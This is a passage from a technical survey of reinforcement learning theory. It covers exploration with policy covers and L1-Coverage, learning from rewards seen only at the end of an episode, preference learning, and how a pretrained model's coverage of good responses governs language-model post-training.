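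An algorithm called POPLER uses this structure. It first plays random core policies and uses importance sampling to estimate how often each π reaches its special states and what it earns on the way. When some π reaches a special state with probability of at least order ε/D, POPLER uses π to return there and plays random core policies from that point. The spanning capacity limits the number of such states to the order of D·C_span/ε. The value of every policy then follows from a small chain that links its special states. The number of episodes is of order

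(1/ε² + H·D⁶·C_span/ε⁴)·K²·log(|Π|/δ),

up to logarithmic factors.

The sunflower condition is not enough without a small C_span. In a binary tree, let Π contain one policy for each path from the root to a leaf, which follows its path and plays 0 everywhere else. The core can be just the always-0 policy, and each policy's special states can be the H states on its path, so K = 1 and D = H. But C_span is 2^H, and finding a reward at an unknown leaf takes on the order of 2^H episodes.

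*Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, the thesis that collects many of these results, asks whether a weaker bound in C_span alone could hold for ordinary episodes. The conjectured number of episodes is

ε^(−O(log C_span))·poly(H, log|Π|, log(1/δ)),

which is quasi-polynomial, since the exponent grows with the logarithm of the capacity. The lower bound above is compatible with it. One idea for a proof is to let the learner discover the core and the special states while it explores, instead of fixing them for the class in advance, because only the states that the actual environment makes reachable matter. The thesis also asks whether every class that is learnable from ordinary episodes must have some structure like a sunflower.

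*Question 5.1 on Online Agnostic Policy Learning*, a 2026 note on the conjecture, states that a polynomial bound holds for two-action classes in which the rule for each step can be chosen independently, and refers to an unpublished supplement for the proof. If that bound holds, the difficulty lies in classes whose rules at different steps depend on each other, for example because a policy may deviate only once. The note listed the general question as open in March 2026, and it appears to have still been open in December.

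## Computing a set of policies that covers the state space

GOLF and related algorithms need few episodes, but nobody knows how to run their optimistic search quickly in general. If the learner could compute a set of policies that together cover the state space, it could collect its own data with them and then run fitted Q-iteration, which needs only ordinary regressions.

Such data would serve any reward function, so researchers usually study the problem as reward-free exploration. The learner explores without seeing rewards and must then be able to find a near-optimal policy for any reward function. According to the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the number of episodes this takes in a tabular problem with |X| states and A actions is proportional to |X|²·A, compared with |X|·A for a single reward function. The extra factor of |X| is unavoidable, but exploring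 without rewards takes fewer episodes in total once the learner faces more than about |X| reward functions.

### An average density ratio

Amortila, Foster and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Scalable Online Exploration via Coverability*, propose an objective called L1-Coverage. Let p be a probability distribution over policies, and let d_h^p be the average occupancy of a policy drawn from p. The L1-Coverage of p at step h is

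Ψ_{h,ε}(p) = the largest value, over π in Π, of E under d_h^π of [ d_h^π(x,a) / (d_h^p(x,a) + ε·d_h^π(x,a)) ].

Here ε is a smoothing term between 0 and 1, not the accuracy. A p with small L1-Coverage is a policy cover. Unlike C_conc, L1-Coverage averages the density ratio over the state-action pairs that π visits.

In the environment with rooms L and R, suppose half the episodes of a cover start with action a and half with b, and the second action is uniformly random. The cover visits each pair in L with probability 0.275 and each pair in R with probability 0.225. For the policy that plays a and then left, the average ratio with ε = 0 is 0.9²/0.275 + 0.1²/0.225 = 2.99. The value is the same for the policies that play b. The table shows how both measures at step 2 change with the share of episodes that start with a.

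| Share starting with a | Largest ratio | L1-Coverage, ε = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 8/17 | 3.4 | 3.10 |
| 1/2 | 3.6 | 2.99 |
| 9/10 | 9.4 | 7.6 |
| All | 16 | 12.9 |

The smoothing term caps every ratio at 1/ε. Suppose some policy reaches a cupboard in one episode out of a thousand and no policy in the cover ever does. Without smoothing, the largest ratio is infinite, but with ε = 0.01 the cupboard adds only 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 to the objective.

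If g is a function with values between 0 and B, such as the size of a Bellman error, Amortila and colleagues prove that its average under any π in Π is at most

2·√(Ψ·E under d_h^p of [g²]) + Ψ·ε·B.

So with a complete function class F and n episodes per step collected with the covers, fitted Q-iteration returns a policy that is suboptimal by at most a constant times H·(√(Ψ·log(H|F|/δ)/n) + Ψ·ε), where Ψ is the largest value over the steps. This is the earlier guarantee with Ψ in place of C_conc, plus a small error from the smoothing.

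An older approach maximises the entropy of the states the learner visits, which *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (2026) describes as the standard formulation. Entropy depends on the number of states. If a thousand equally likely images replace L, the learner maximises entropy at step 2 by always playing a, because spreading its visits over the images adds more entropy than balancing them between the rooms. That cover has an L1-Coverage of 12.9. The images do not affect L1-Coverage itself, because the probability of each image cancels in the ratio.

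### Why L1-coverability never exceeds C_cov

The L1-coverability of an environment is the smallest L1-Coverage that any distribution p over Π achieves at a step, maximized over steps. In the environment with L and R, it is 2.99 for ε = 0, while C_cov is 3.4.

It is not obvious that L1-coverability never exceeds C_cov, because C_cov allows any distribution μ, while a cover has to consist of policies that the learner can play. Suppose a problem has one decision, a thousand equally likely contexts and two actions, and Π contains one policy for each context, which plays action 1 in that context and action 0 elsewhere. The uniform distribution over context-action pairs gives C_cov = 2. Any mixture of these policies plays action 1 in some context on at most one in a thousand visits, so the largest ratio of a policy's visit probability to the mixture's is at least 1,000. L1-Coverage instead averages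 this ratio over the policy's own visits, and each policy meets its own context only once in a thousand episodes on average. Under the uniform mixture, that context adds 1,000/1,000 = 1 to the average and the others together add 1, so L1-Coverage is 2.

The general proof uses a game. Fix a step, and let μ be the distribution that attains C_cov there. Smoothing only lowers the objective, so we can set ε = 0. Since d^π is at most C_cov·μ for every policy, replacing one factor d^π in the numerator gives

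Ψ(p) ≤ C_cov × the largest value, over π, of the sum over (x,a) of d^π(x,a)·μ(x,a)/d^p(x,a).

It remains to find a p for which the last factor is at most 1. Let the learner choose p and an opponent choose a distribution q over policies, with the sum as the opponent's payoff. The payoff is linear in q and convex in p, so by the minimax theorem it does not matter who moves first. If the opponent moves first, the learner can copy q. The two occupancies then cancel, and what is left is a sum of μ, which is at most 1. Hence L1-coverability is at most C_cov. (To avoid dividing by zero, Amortila and colleagues keep a small multiple of μ in the denominator and let it shrink to zero.)

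### Repeated planning in a known model

Even when the learner knows the transition probabilities, it can't optimise L1-Coverage directly with a standard planner, because the objective contains the square of d^π and an expected reward is linear in d^π. The replacement of d^π by a multiple of μ solves this too. Given a distribution μ with concentrability C at step h, the algorithm runs 1/ε rounds. In round t it finds the policy with the highest expected reward for

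r_t(x,a) = μ(x,a) / (N_t(x,a) + C·μ(x,a)),

where N_t(x,a) is the sum of the earlier policies' occupancies. It returns the uniform mixture of all the policies.

In the earlier example with L and R, a uniform μ gives μ = 0.25 and C = 3.6. All pairs have the same reward in the first round, and we suppose that the planner picks a and then left.

| Round | Policy | N at (L, left) | N at (L, right) | N at (R, left) | N at (R, right) |
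|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, then left | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | b, then right | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 3 | b, then right in L and left in R | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 4 | a, then right | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

After four rounds the mixture has an L1-Coverage of 3.64 with ε = 0, not far above the optimum of 2.99.

In general, the mixture's L1-Coverage is at most 6·C·log(2/ε). In the proof, rewards only fall as N_t grows, so the best reward still available at the end is at most the average over all rounds. The logarithmic sum that bounded GOLF's regret also bounds this average.

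The learner needs μ as an input, but μ is often easy to write down for a known model. In a table, μ can be uniform over all pairs, and r_t is then proportional to 1/(1 + N_t). The exploration algorithm for small tables in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) uses nearly the same count-based reward, 1/(c + N) for a constant c. In a block MDP, μ can weight the hidden states and actions equally. When no μ is available, Amortila and colleagues replace μ(x) in the reward with the probability of the transition that just led to x. The bound then becomes 5·A·C_push·log(2/ε), which can be far worse. In the house whose television never changes channel, C_push was 1,700 and C_cov was 3.4.

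### Exploring an unknown environment

The CODEX algorithm extends this to unknown environments, given a class M of models that contains the true one. In each episode it does the following.

1. Fit a model to all trajectories so far by maximum likelihood.
2. For every step of the horizon, compute a policy cover for the fitted model with the planner above.
3. Pick one of the H covers at random, draw a policy from it, play it once and record the trajectory.

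If a cover for the fitted model fails to cover the real environment, the new trajectories tend to be inconsistent with the model, and the next fit improves. At the end, the algorithm returns, for each step, the average of the covers it computed.

Suppose every model in M has a coverability of at most C_cov. After a number of episodes of order

H⁸·C_cov³·log(|M|/δ)/ε⁴,

up to logarithmic factors, the covers have an L1-Coverage of at most 12·H·C_cov. A similar theorem uses L1-coverability instead, with its fourth power, H¹² and ε⁶. These were the first guarantees for reward-free exploration under low coverability that are efficient in both episodes and computation, provided that maximum likelihood and planning are easy.

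The polynomial sample bounds are large. L1-Coverage never exceeds 1/ε, so the first theorem is informative only if ε is below 1/(12·H·C_cov). With H = C_cov = 10 and a million models, reaching that ε takes about 3 × 10²⁴ episodes. A variant for a single reward function, which plays the fitted model's optimal policy half the time, finds a 0.1-optimal policy after about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ episodes, compared with 1.4 million for GOLF.

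A model must also predict whole images, so log|M| can grow with the number of images. CODEX.W, the model-free version, needs two other classes:

- W contains the ratio P(x′|x,a)/d^π(x′) for every policy π, where d^π(x′) is the probability that π reaches x′.
- A value class contains every policy's Q-function when the reward is a function in W.

In a block MDP, the probability of the image given its hidden state cancels in the first ratio, so a class Φ of candidate decoders gives a class W with log|W| of order |S|²·A + log|Φ|. This argument fails with exogenous noise, because the ratio then also depends on how the noise changes over time.

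CODEX.W builds the covers from the first step to the last. It estimates the rewards from samples and passes them to PSDP, which draws its starting states from the covers already built. Like GLOW, it works with density ratios, but it estimates them directly. To estimate the ratio of two distributions, it maximises the average of log w over samples from the first minus the average of w over samples from the second. At each point the best w solves (first probability)/w = (second probability), so w is the ratio. The number of episodes is of order

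H·A·log(|W|/δ)/ε⁴ + H⁴·A·log(|Q|/δ)/ε⁵,

where Q is the value class. The resulting covers satisfy a bound proportional to H·C_push·log(1/ε), so persistent noise hurts here as well. Amortila and colleagues present this as a proof of concept.

### Two control tasks

The experiments test only the planner. In MountainCar, a car in a valley has to build up momentum to climb out. Every evaluation started from the same point near the bottom. Positions and velocities were divided into 132 cells, which with three actions gives 396 cell-action pairs, and μ was uniform over these pairs. Twenty policies were trained in sequence, each with 1,000 updates of REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. The baselines were uniformly random actions and MaxEnt, a 2019 algorithm that maximises entropy by the same kind of repeated planning.

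Over ten runs, the L1-Coverage policies visited about twice as many cells as either baseline, and only they explored both hills. MaxEnt's cover had slightly higher entropy even though it reached fewer cells, which suggests that entropy is a poor proxy for exploration. In Pendulum, both methods reached all 64 cells.

This supports the idea that a standard policy optimiser can make use of the reward, but it provides little evidence about the huge state spaces that the theorems concern. Both tasks fit in a small table, and REINFORCE trained from random starting positions, which made its search easier. The experiments also used a modified reward, with C·μ in the denominator multiplied by 10⁻⁴. A pair with N = 1 therefore earned about a ten-thousandth of the reward of an unvisited pair, instead of half as in the original formula.

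### Which regression problems exploration requires

CODEX assumes access to subroutines that solve maximum likelihood and planning problems efficiently. Theorists call such an assumed subroutine a computational oracle, and an algorithm is oracle-efficient if it runs in polynomial time when each oracle call counts as one step. Some assumption of this kind is necessary because learning in block MDPs is at least as hard as the supervised problem of learning the decoder, which is intractable for many decoder classes, as *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) notes.

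Rohatgi and Foster's *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles* asks which oracle is the weakest that suffices for reward-free exploration in block MDPs. The goal is a set of policies in which, for each hidden state, one policy reaches that state nearly as often as possible. They compare two regression problems for a decoder class Φ:

- In one-context regression, the learner sees pairs (x, y), where the average of y depends only on the hidden state of x, and has to predict that average.
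- In two-context regression, it sees triples (x, x′, y), where the average of y depends on the hidden states of both observations.

One-context regression is enough to estimate value functions. But *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (2024) showed, under a cryptographic assumption, that it is not enough for exploration with ordinary episodes. For some decoder classes, a learner that can solve one-context regression still needs exponential time to explore, unless the regression solutions are exponentially accurate.

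Two-context regression is enough to compute such a set of policies. Like HOMER, the algorithm trains a predictor to distinguish real transitions (x, x′) from spliced ones, in which x and x′ come from different transitions. It then groups the next observations x′ on which the predictions agree and uses PSDP to find, for each group, a policy that reaches it.

It is also necessary for almost every decoder class, because anyone with an exploration algorithm can use it to solve two-context regression. For each triple (x, x′, y), with y equal to 0 or 1, one simulates an episode of two steps:

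1. Show the explorer x, and let its action be a guess g between 0 and 1.
2. Show it x′ with probability 1 − (g − y)², and otherwise an observation that marks a dead end.

If y = 1, a guess of 0.8 leads to x′ with probability 0.96, and a guess of 0.2 leads to x′ with probability 0.36. To reach a hidden state s as often as possible, a policy therefore has to predict y accurately from x when x′ belongs to s. The explorer returns such a policy for every s. One-context regression, which also reduces to exploration, then estimates from x′ which policy's guess to trust.

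Resets make the computation easier. A learner that can return to earlier observations can fix one of them, x_i, and an action a. It samples next observations x′ from x_i and from other starting points, then predicts from x′ alone whether the transition started from x_i with action a. This is a one-context regression problem, and Rohatgi and Foster prove that one-context regression suffices for exploration with resets. RVFS also relies on resets, but its regression must handle data that no function in the class fits exactly.

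Beyond block MDPs, a problem can have small sample complexity and still be computationally intractable. Rohatgi and Foster construct combination locks with observations in n-dimensional space, where a hidden hyperplane separates the good state from the bad one. One-context regression for hyperplanes takes polynomial time. At each step there are only two possible next-state distributions, so C_push is at most 2 and C_cov at most 2A. But if a standard cryptographic assumption about noisy linear equations holds, no polynomial-time learner that doesn't know the hyperplane can distinguish either distribution from pure noise. Such a learner can't tell whether its last action was correct, even with resets, although polynomially many samples contain the information. This is consistent with the theorem for CODEX, because at least one of CODEX's two subroutines must be intractable here.

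These locks are low-rank MDPs in which, unlike in block MDPs, the ratio of two transition probabilities can depend on every detail of the next observation, not just its hidden state. This suggests that classes of density ratios, like the one CODEX.W uses, matter for computation as well as sample size.

Work from 2026 measures these computational requirements more finely. *Breaking the Computational Barrier* (2026) gives an actor-critic algorithm for low-rank MDPs and counts the calls to a supervised learner and the accuracy each call needs. CODEX calls its estimator and planner in every episode, while *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Double Oracle Efficiency* (2026) reduces both kinds of call for small tabular MDPs and linear MDPs. For linear classes that satisfy Bellman completeness, *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (2026)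 computes policy covers with ordinary regression when there are finitely many actions. The main difficulty is that a feature direction missing from the cover at one step causes larger gaps at later steps. No efficient algorithm was known for random transitions with many actions.

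## Rewards seen only at the end of an episode

GOLF and the other value-based algorithms compare f_h(x,a) with that step's reward plus the value of the next state, so they need a reward after every step. Language models trained to solve problems usually don't get one. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes the typical case, in which only the final answer is scored for correctness.

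In the theory, the learner sees a trajectory τ = (x_1, a_1, …, x_H, a_H) and a single outcome r, whose average given the trajectory is

R(τ) = R_1(x_1,a_1) + … + R_H(x_H,a_H).

The credit assignment problem is to work out which actions contributed to the total reward. A total of 0.4 after two steps could come from rewards of 0.2 and 0.2 or from rewards of 0 and 0.4.

Noise makes it harder to learn from rewards seen only at the end of an episode. Suppose that rewards go up to 1 per step and that one of two actions is better by Δ at each of the H steps. If the total reward seen at the end is always either 0 or H, its standard deviation is about H/2, so detecting a difference of Δ takes on the order of H²/Δ² episodes. Choosing the worse action at every step loses ε = HΔ in total, so the number of episodes is on the order of H⁴/ε². If each step's reward were seen separately, with a standard deviation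 of at most 1/2, on the order of H²/ε² episodes would be enough in this example. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) proves that H⁴/ε² is the worst-case order for logged data that cover the optimal policy within a constant factor. With step-by-step rewards, the worst-case order is H³/ε².

### Fitting values and rewards together

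Chen, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie study the online problem in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, with total rewards between 0 and 1. Their learner has three function classes:

- F contains Q*.
- ℛ contains the true reward function.
- G contains F and the backup of every function in F under every reward function in ℛ.

G must satisfy Bellman completeness for many reward functions at once, which is a stronger condition than GOLF requires. Each round of the algorithm has two stages.

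1. Choose the pair (f, R) in F × ℛ that maximises η·(the value of f at the start state) − L_BE(f; R) − L_RM(R). The reward loss L_RM is the sum of squared differences between R(τ) and the observed outcomes. The Bellman loss L_BE is GOLF's corrected squared loss, with R_h(x,a) in place of the missing reward and G in place of F in the subtracted minimum.
2. Let π be the greedy policy of f. For each h from 1 to H, play one episode that follows π for h steps and then a fixed reference policy. Add all H trajectories and outcomes to the data.

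The reference policy can be arbitrary, such as always taking the same action. After T rounds, the algorithm returns one of its greedy policies at random. It needs on the order of H²·C_cov·log N/ε² rounds, where N is the size of the largest class at any step. Each round takes H episodes, so the total is of order

H³·C_cov·log N/ε²,

up to logarithmic factors. This is one factor of H more than GOLF needs. With H = C_cov = 10, ε = 0.1 and a million functions, it comes to 14 million episodes instead of 1.4 million.

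Fitting the rewards first and then running GOLF on the fitted rewards would be simpler, but Chen and co-authors show that this can keep failing no matter how long it runs. Their example has two steps with one state each, and only the second action matters.

| Reward function | Step 1, either action | Step 2, action a | Step 2, action b |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Rival | 0 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

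While the learner plays b at step 2, both reward functions predict an outcome of 0.39, so the fit may select the rival. Under the rival, b is the better action, so the learner keeps playing it and loses 0.01 in every episode. Choosing values and rewards together avoids this. The true rewards and their Q* fit the same data perfectly and predict 0.40 for the best policy, while the rival and its Q* predict 0.39. Once the data have ruled out mismatched pairs of values and rewards, the optimistic learner therefore plays a, and the outcome of 0.40 contradicts the rival's prediction of 0.38.

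### Coverability for reward errors

Let (f, R̂) be the pair that the algorithm chooses in some round. Apart from terms that the two losses control, the loss of its greedy policy π is at most

sum over h of E[f_h − 𝒯̂_h f_{h+1}] + E[R̂(τ) − R(τ)], both under π,

where 𝒯̂ is the Bellman backup with the estimated rewards. Each Bellman error depends on one state-action pair, so the argument from GOLF's proof applies to the first part without change.

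The reward error R̂(τ) − R(τ) depends on the whole trajectory, but C_cov limits only how far probability can shift between state-action pairs. Bounding the error at each step separately would not work either, because the data do not make the per-step errors small. In the example, the rival is wrong by −0.20 at step 1 and by +0.20 for action b at step 2. These errors cancel, so no outcome after b reveals them.

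The proof moves the errors between steps until they become visible. Let D_h(x,a) be the error of the estimated reward at step h, and let Δ_h(x) be the average sum of the errors from step h onwards if the reference policy takes over in state x. Set Δ_1 and Δ_{H+1} to 0, and define

g_h = D_h(x_h,a_h) + Δ_{h+1}(x_{h+1}) − Δ_h(x_h).

The Δ terms cancel when summed over the steps, leaving the total reward error. Each g_h depends on a single transition (x, a, x′). The probability of x′ given (x, a) does not depend on the policy, so it cancels in any ratio. A distribution that covers the pairs (x, a) within C_cov therefore also gives one that covers the transitions within C_cov.

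It remains to show that fitting the data keeps g_h² small under the earlier policies. Consider episodes that switch to the reference policy after step h, and let S_h be the average total error given their first h steps. Then S_h = D_1 + … + D_h + Δ_{h+1}(x_{h+1}), and g_h = S_h − S_{h−1}. Averaging never increases a mean square, so the mean square of S_h is at most that of the total error in those episodes, which the reward loss controls. Each round therefore needs an episode for every switching point. The Cauchy-Schwarz step and the logarithmic sum from GOLF's proof then apply to g_h as they do to Bellman errors.

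If the reference policy in the example always plays b, then Δ_2 = 0.20, so g_1 = −0.20 + 0.20 = 0, and g_2 is 0 for b and 0.18 − 0.20 = −0.02 for a. This removes the undetectable shift between the steps and leaves only the error that trying a would reveal.

### Deterministic transitions and comparisons

If transitions are deterministic, the Bellman equation holds on every transition, not just on average:

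R_h(x_h,a_h) = Q*_h(x_h,a_h) − max over a′ of Q*_{h+1}(x_{h+1},a′).

The outcome predicted from each candidate f is therefore the sum over h of f_h(x_h,a_h) − max_{a′} f_{h+1}(x_{h+1},a′). The learner can fit these predictions to the outcomes by least squares and add the same optimistic term. It needs only a class F that contains Q*, not ℛ or G, and plays one episode per round. The number of episodes is of order H⁴·C′_cov·log|F|/ε², up to logarithmic factors, where C′_cov is the coverability for a given start state, averaged over start states.

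Often a judge can say only which of two trajectories is better. In the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, the judge prefers τ to τ′ with probability e^(cR(τ))/(e^(cR(τ)) + e^(cR(τ′))), where a larger c means a more consistent judge. The algorithm for this setting compares each exploratory trajectory with one from the reference policy and replaces the squared reward loss with a logistic one. Since comparisons depend only on differences in reward, it also subtracts the estimated value of the reference policy from the optimistic term. The sample size has the same order as before, times a factor that depends on c. The proof uses a constant of 4e^(2c)/c², which is about 30 for c = 1 and 3,500 for c = 5. At c = 5, the better trajectory wins so reliably that the comparisons carry little information about the size of the difference.

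### A total that hides the answer

With low coverability, then, outcomes are nearly as good as step-by-step rewards. This changes in problems that are easy because of the structure of their rewards. Chen and co-authors construct a two-step example with a set of unit vectors in d dimensions, any two of which have an inner product of at most 2/3. Such a set can contain about 1.5^(d/2) vectors. One of them, v, is the unknown parameter. The learner's first action is a vector a from the set, which leads to a state labelled a, and the second action has no effect. The average rewards are

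- (a·v + 1 + max{a·v − 2/3, 0})/3 at step 1, and
- (1 − a·v)/3 at step 2.

The a·v terms cancel in the total reward, so the average outcome is 2/3 for every vector except v, for which it is 7/9. A learner that sees only outcomes faces a bandit problem with one arm per vector, or about 640 million arms when d = 100. A learner that sees both rewards can use the second, which is linear in v, to find an ε-optimal policy in about d²/ε² episodes. C_cov in this example is at least the number of vectors, so the example does not contradict the upper bound.

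### Covering states and covering trajectories

Several earlier guarantees for learning from comparisons depend on a larger coefficient. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, define trajectory coverability as

C_traj = the smallest value, over distributions μ on whole trajectories, of the largest d^π(τ)/μ(τ),

where d^π(τ) is the probability that π produces τ, and the largest ratio is over policies and trajectories.

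Suppose an episode has H steps, each with one state and two actions. Each step then has two state-action pairs, and a policy can reach either one with certainty, so C_cov = 2. There are 2^H action sequences, and a policy can follow any one of them with certainty, so C_traj = 2^H. For H = 20, C_cov is still 2, while C_traj is about a million.

If the outcome is the sum of a reward for each press, C_cov is the better guide to the difficulty. The learner can press buttons at random and estimate the effect of each press by regressing the outcomes on its choices. If the outcome is instead 1 only when every press is correct, an objective that Ren and Xie study for logged data, random presses succeed on average once in 2^H episodes, as in the combination lock. The data cover every state-action pair within a factor of 2, but the learner needs on the order of 2^H trajectories. Ren and Xie prove this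 lower bound for any offline learner.

XPO, an algorithm for language models by Xie and colleagues, modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to predict comparisons without a separate reward model. XPO adds a term that lowers the probability of responses drawn from the starting model, which pushes the learner towards new ones. For bounded rewards, it needs on the order of C_traj·log|Π|/ε² episodes, up to logarithmic factors. Without this term, DPO can fail even with two possible responses and C_traj ≤ 2. If the training objective penalizes departures from the starting model by β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, DPO may need more than ½·e^(1/(8β)) rounds, or about 134,000 for β = 0.01.

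### Text as a tree

In text generation, the natural state is the prompt plus all the text so far, and an action adds one token, which is a word or part of a word. Transitions are deterministic, and only one path leads to each text. The environment is therefore a tree, and the last state and action together contain the whole response. Xie and colleagues point out in the XPO paper that C_cov and C_traj are therefore equal.

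C_cov depends heavily on the choice of state. In the button example, if the state also records all earlier presses, the task becomes a binary tree and C_cov rises from 2 to 2^H. For text with A possible tokens and no restriction on Π, C_cov = A^H. With 50,000 possible tokens and responses of 100 tokens, this is about 10^470. The sample size of order H³·C_cov/ε² is still correct, but it is useless here unless Π is much smaller.

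In practice, training starts from a pretrained model, which already assigns negligible probability to nearly all of these texts. Recent theory therefore focuses on how well that model covers good responses, much as offline theory focuses on how well the logging policy covers the optimal policy.

### Coverage by the pretrained model

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, use the coefficient

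C_ref = the largest value of π*_β(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over prompts x and responses y,

where π_ref is the pretrained model and π*_β maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from π_ref. This is the single-policy concentrability of π*_β, with whole responses as actions and π_ref as the logger.

They count the rewards that a learner requests separately from the responses that it samples. For models whose responses have probabilities proportional to π_ref(y|x)·exp(θ·φ(x,y)/β), with d known features φ, a number of rewards of order d²/ε² is enough however poor the coverage. But any algorithm that reaches the model only by sampling needs at least on the order of

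min{C_ref, exp(R_max/β)}

samples in the worst case, where R_max is the largest possible reward. Their algorithm SpannerSampling comes close to this limit. It uses samples from the pretrained model to narrow the search, and needs a number of samples polynomial in C_ref and the number of rewards. Good coverage is thus necessary for fast computation but not for using few rewards.

Suppose exactly one response of 100 tokens is correct, with reward 1, and the pretrained model gives each of its tokens a probability of 0.87. The whole response has a probability of 0.87^100, about one in 1.1 million. For β = 0.05, C_ref is also about 1.1 million. For β = 0.1 it is only 21,600, because the penalty is so strong that π*_β gives the correct response just 2% of the time.

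At each token, the pretrained model covers the correct response within a factor of 1/0.87 ≈ 1.15. Foster and colleagues show that token-level coverage can replace coverage of whole responses if the learner can restart from partial responses and the regularised optimal value function is linear in known features. Restarting is easy for text because the learner only has to feed the partial response back to the model.

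A maximum over all prompts can exaggerate the difficulty. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) instead uses the average over prompts of 1/π_ref(Y*|x), where Y* is the set of optimal responses to x. If a prompt has a thousand optimal responses, each with probability one in a million, the value for that prompt is 1,000. The average is still infinite if π_ref gives zero probability to every optimal response for even one prompt that occurs with positive probability.

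Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, avoid this with a quantile. Their Q(ε) is, roughly, the probability of a correct response that the pretrained model exceeds on all but a fraction ε of prompts. They study models that are linear in fixed features, with one correct response of N tokens per prompt and k possible tokens. Their policy-gradient method reaches an error rate of ε with a number of reward queries of order

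(min{1/Q(ε), k^N} + 1/ε)/γ²,

up to logarithmic factors, where γ is the margin by which correct tokens beat incorrect ones. They also prove a nearly matching lower bound. Unlike Foster and colleagues' bound on the number of rewards, this one grows when coverage is poor. A reward that is linear in d features makes wrong responses informative about the right one, but a verdict of "incorrect" rules out just one response.

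If the learner can instead check after each token whether the response so far is correct, k^N falls to about N·k. For 20 tokens with ten options each, that is about 200 instead of 10^20.

Experiments on real models are consistent with this. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a model that had already seen the correct derivations of a mathematical task rose from 26.6% to 85.9% exact matches after training on a reward for the final answer. The unmodified base model rose from 3.9% to 10.2%, and a version that started at 0% stayed at 0%. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu compared Qwen3-8B with its base model on mathematics problems. Post-training had raised the probability of a correct answer on problems where the base model already had some chance, but on the hardest problems the estimated probability was zero for both models.
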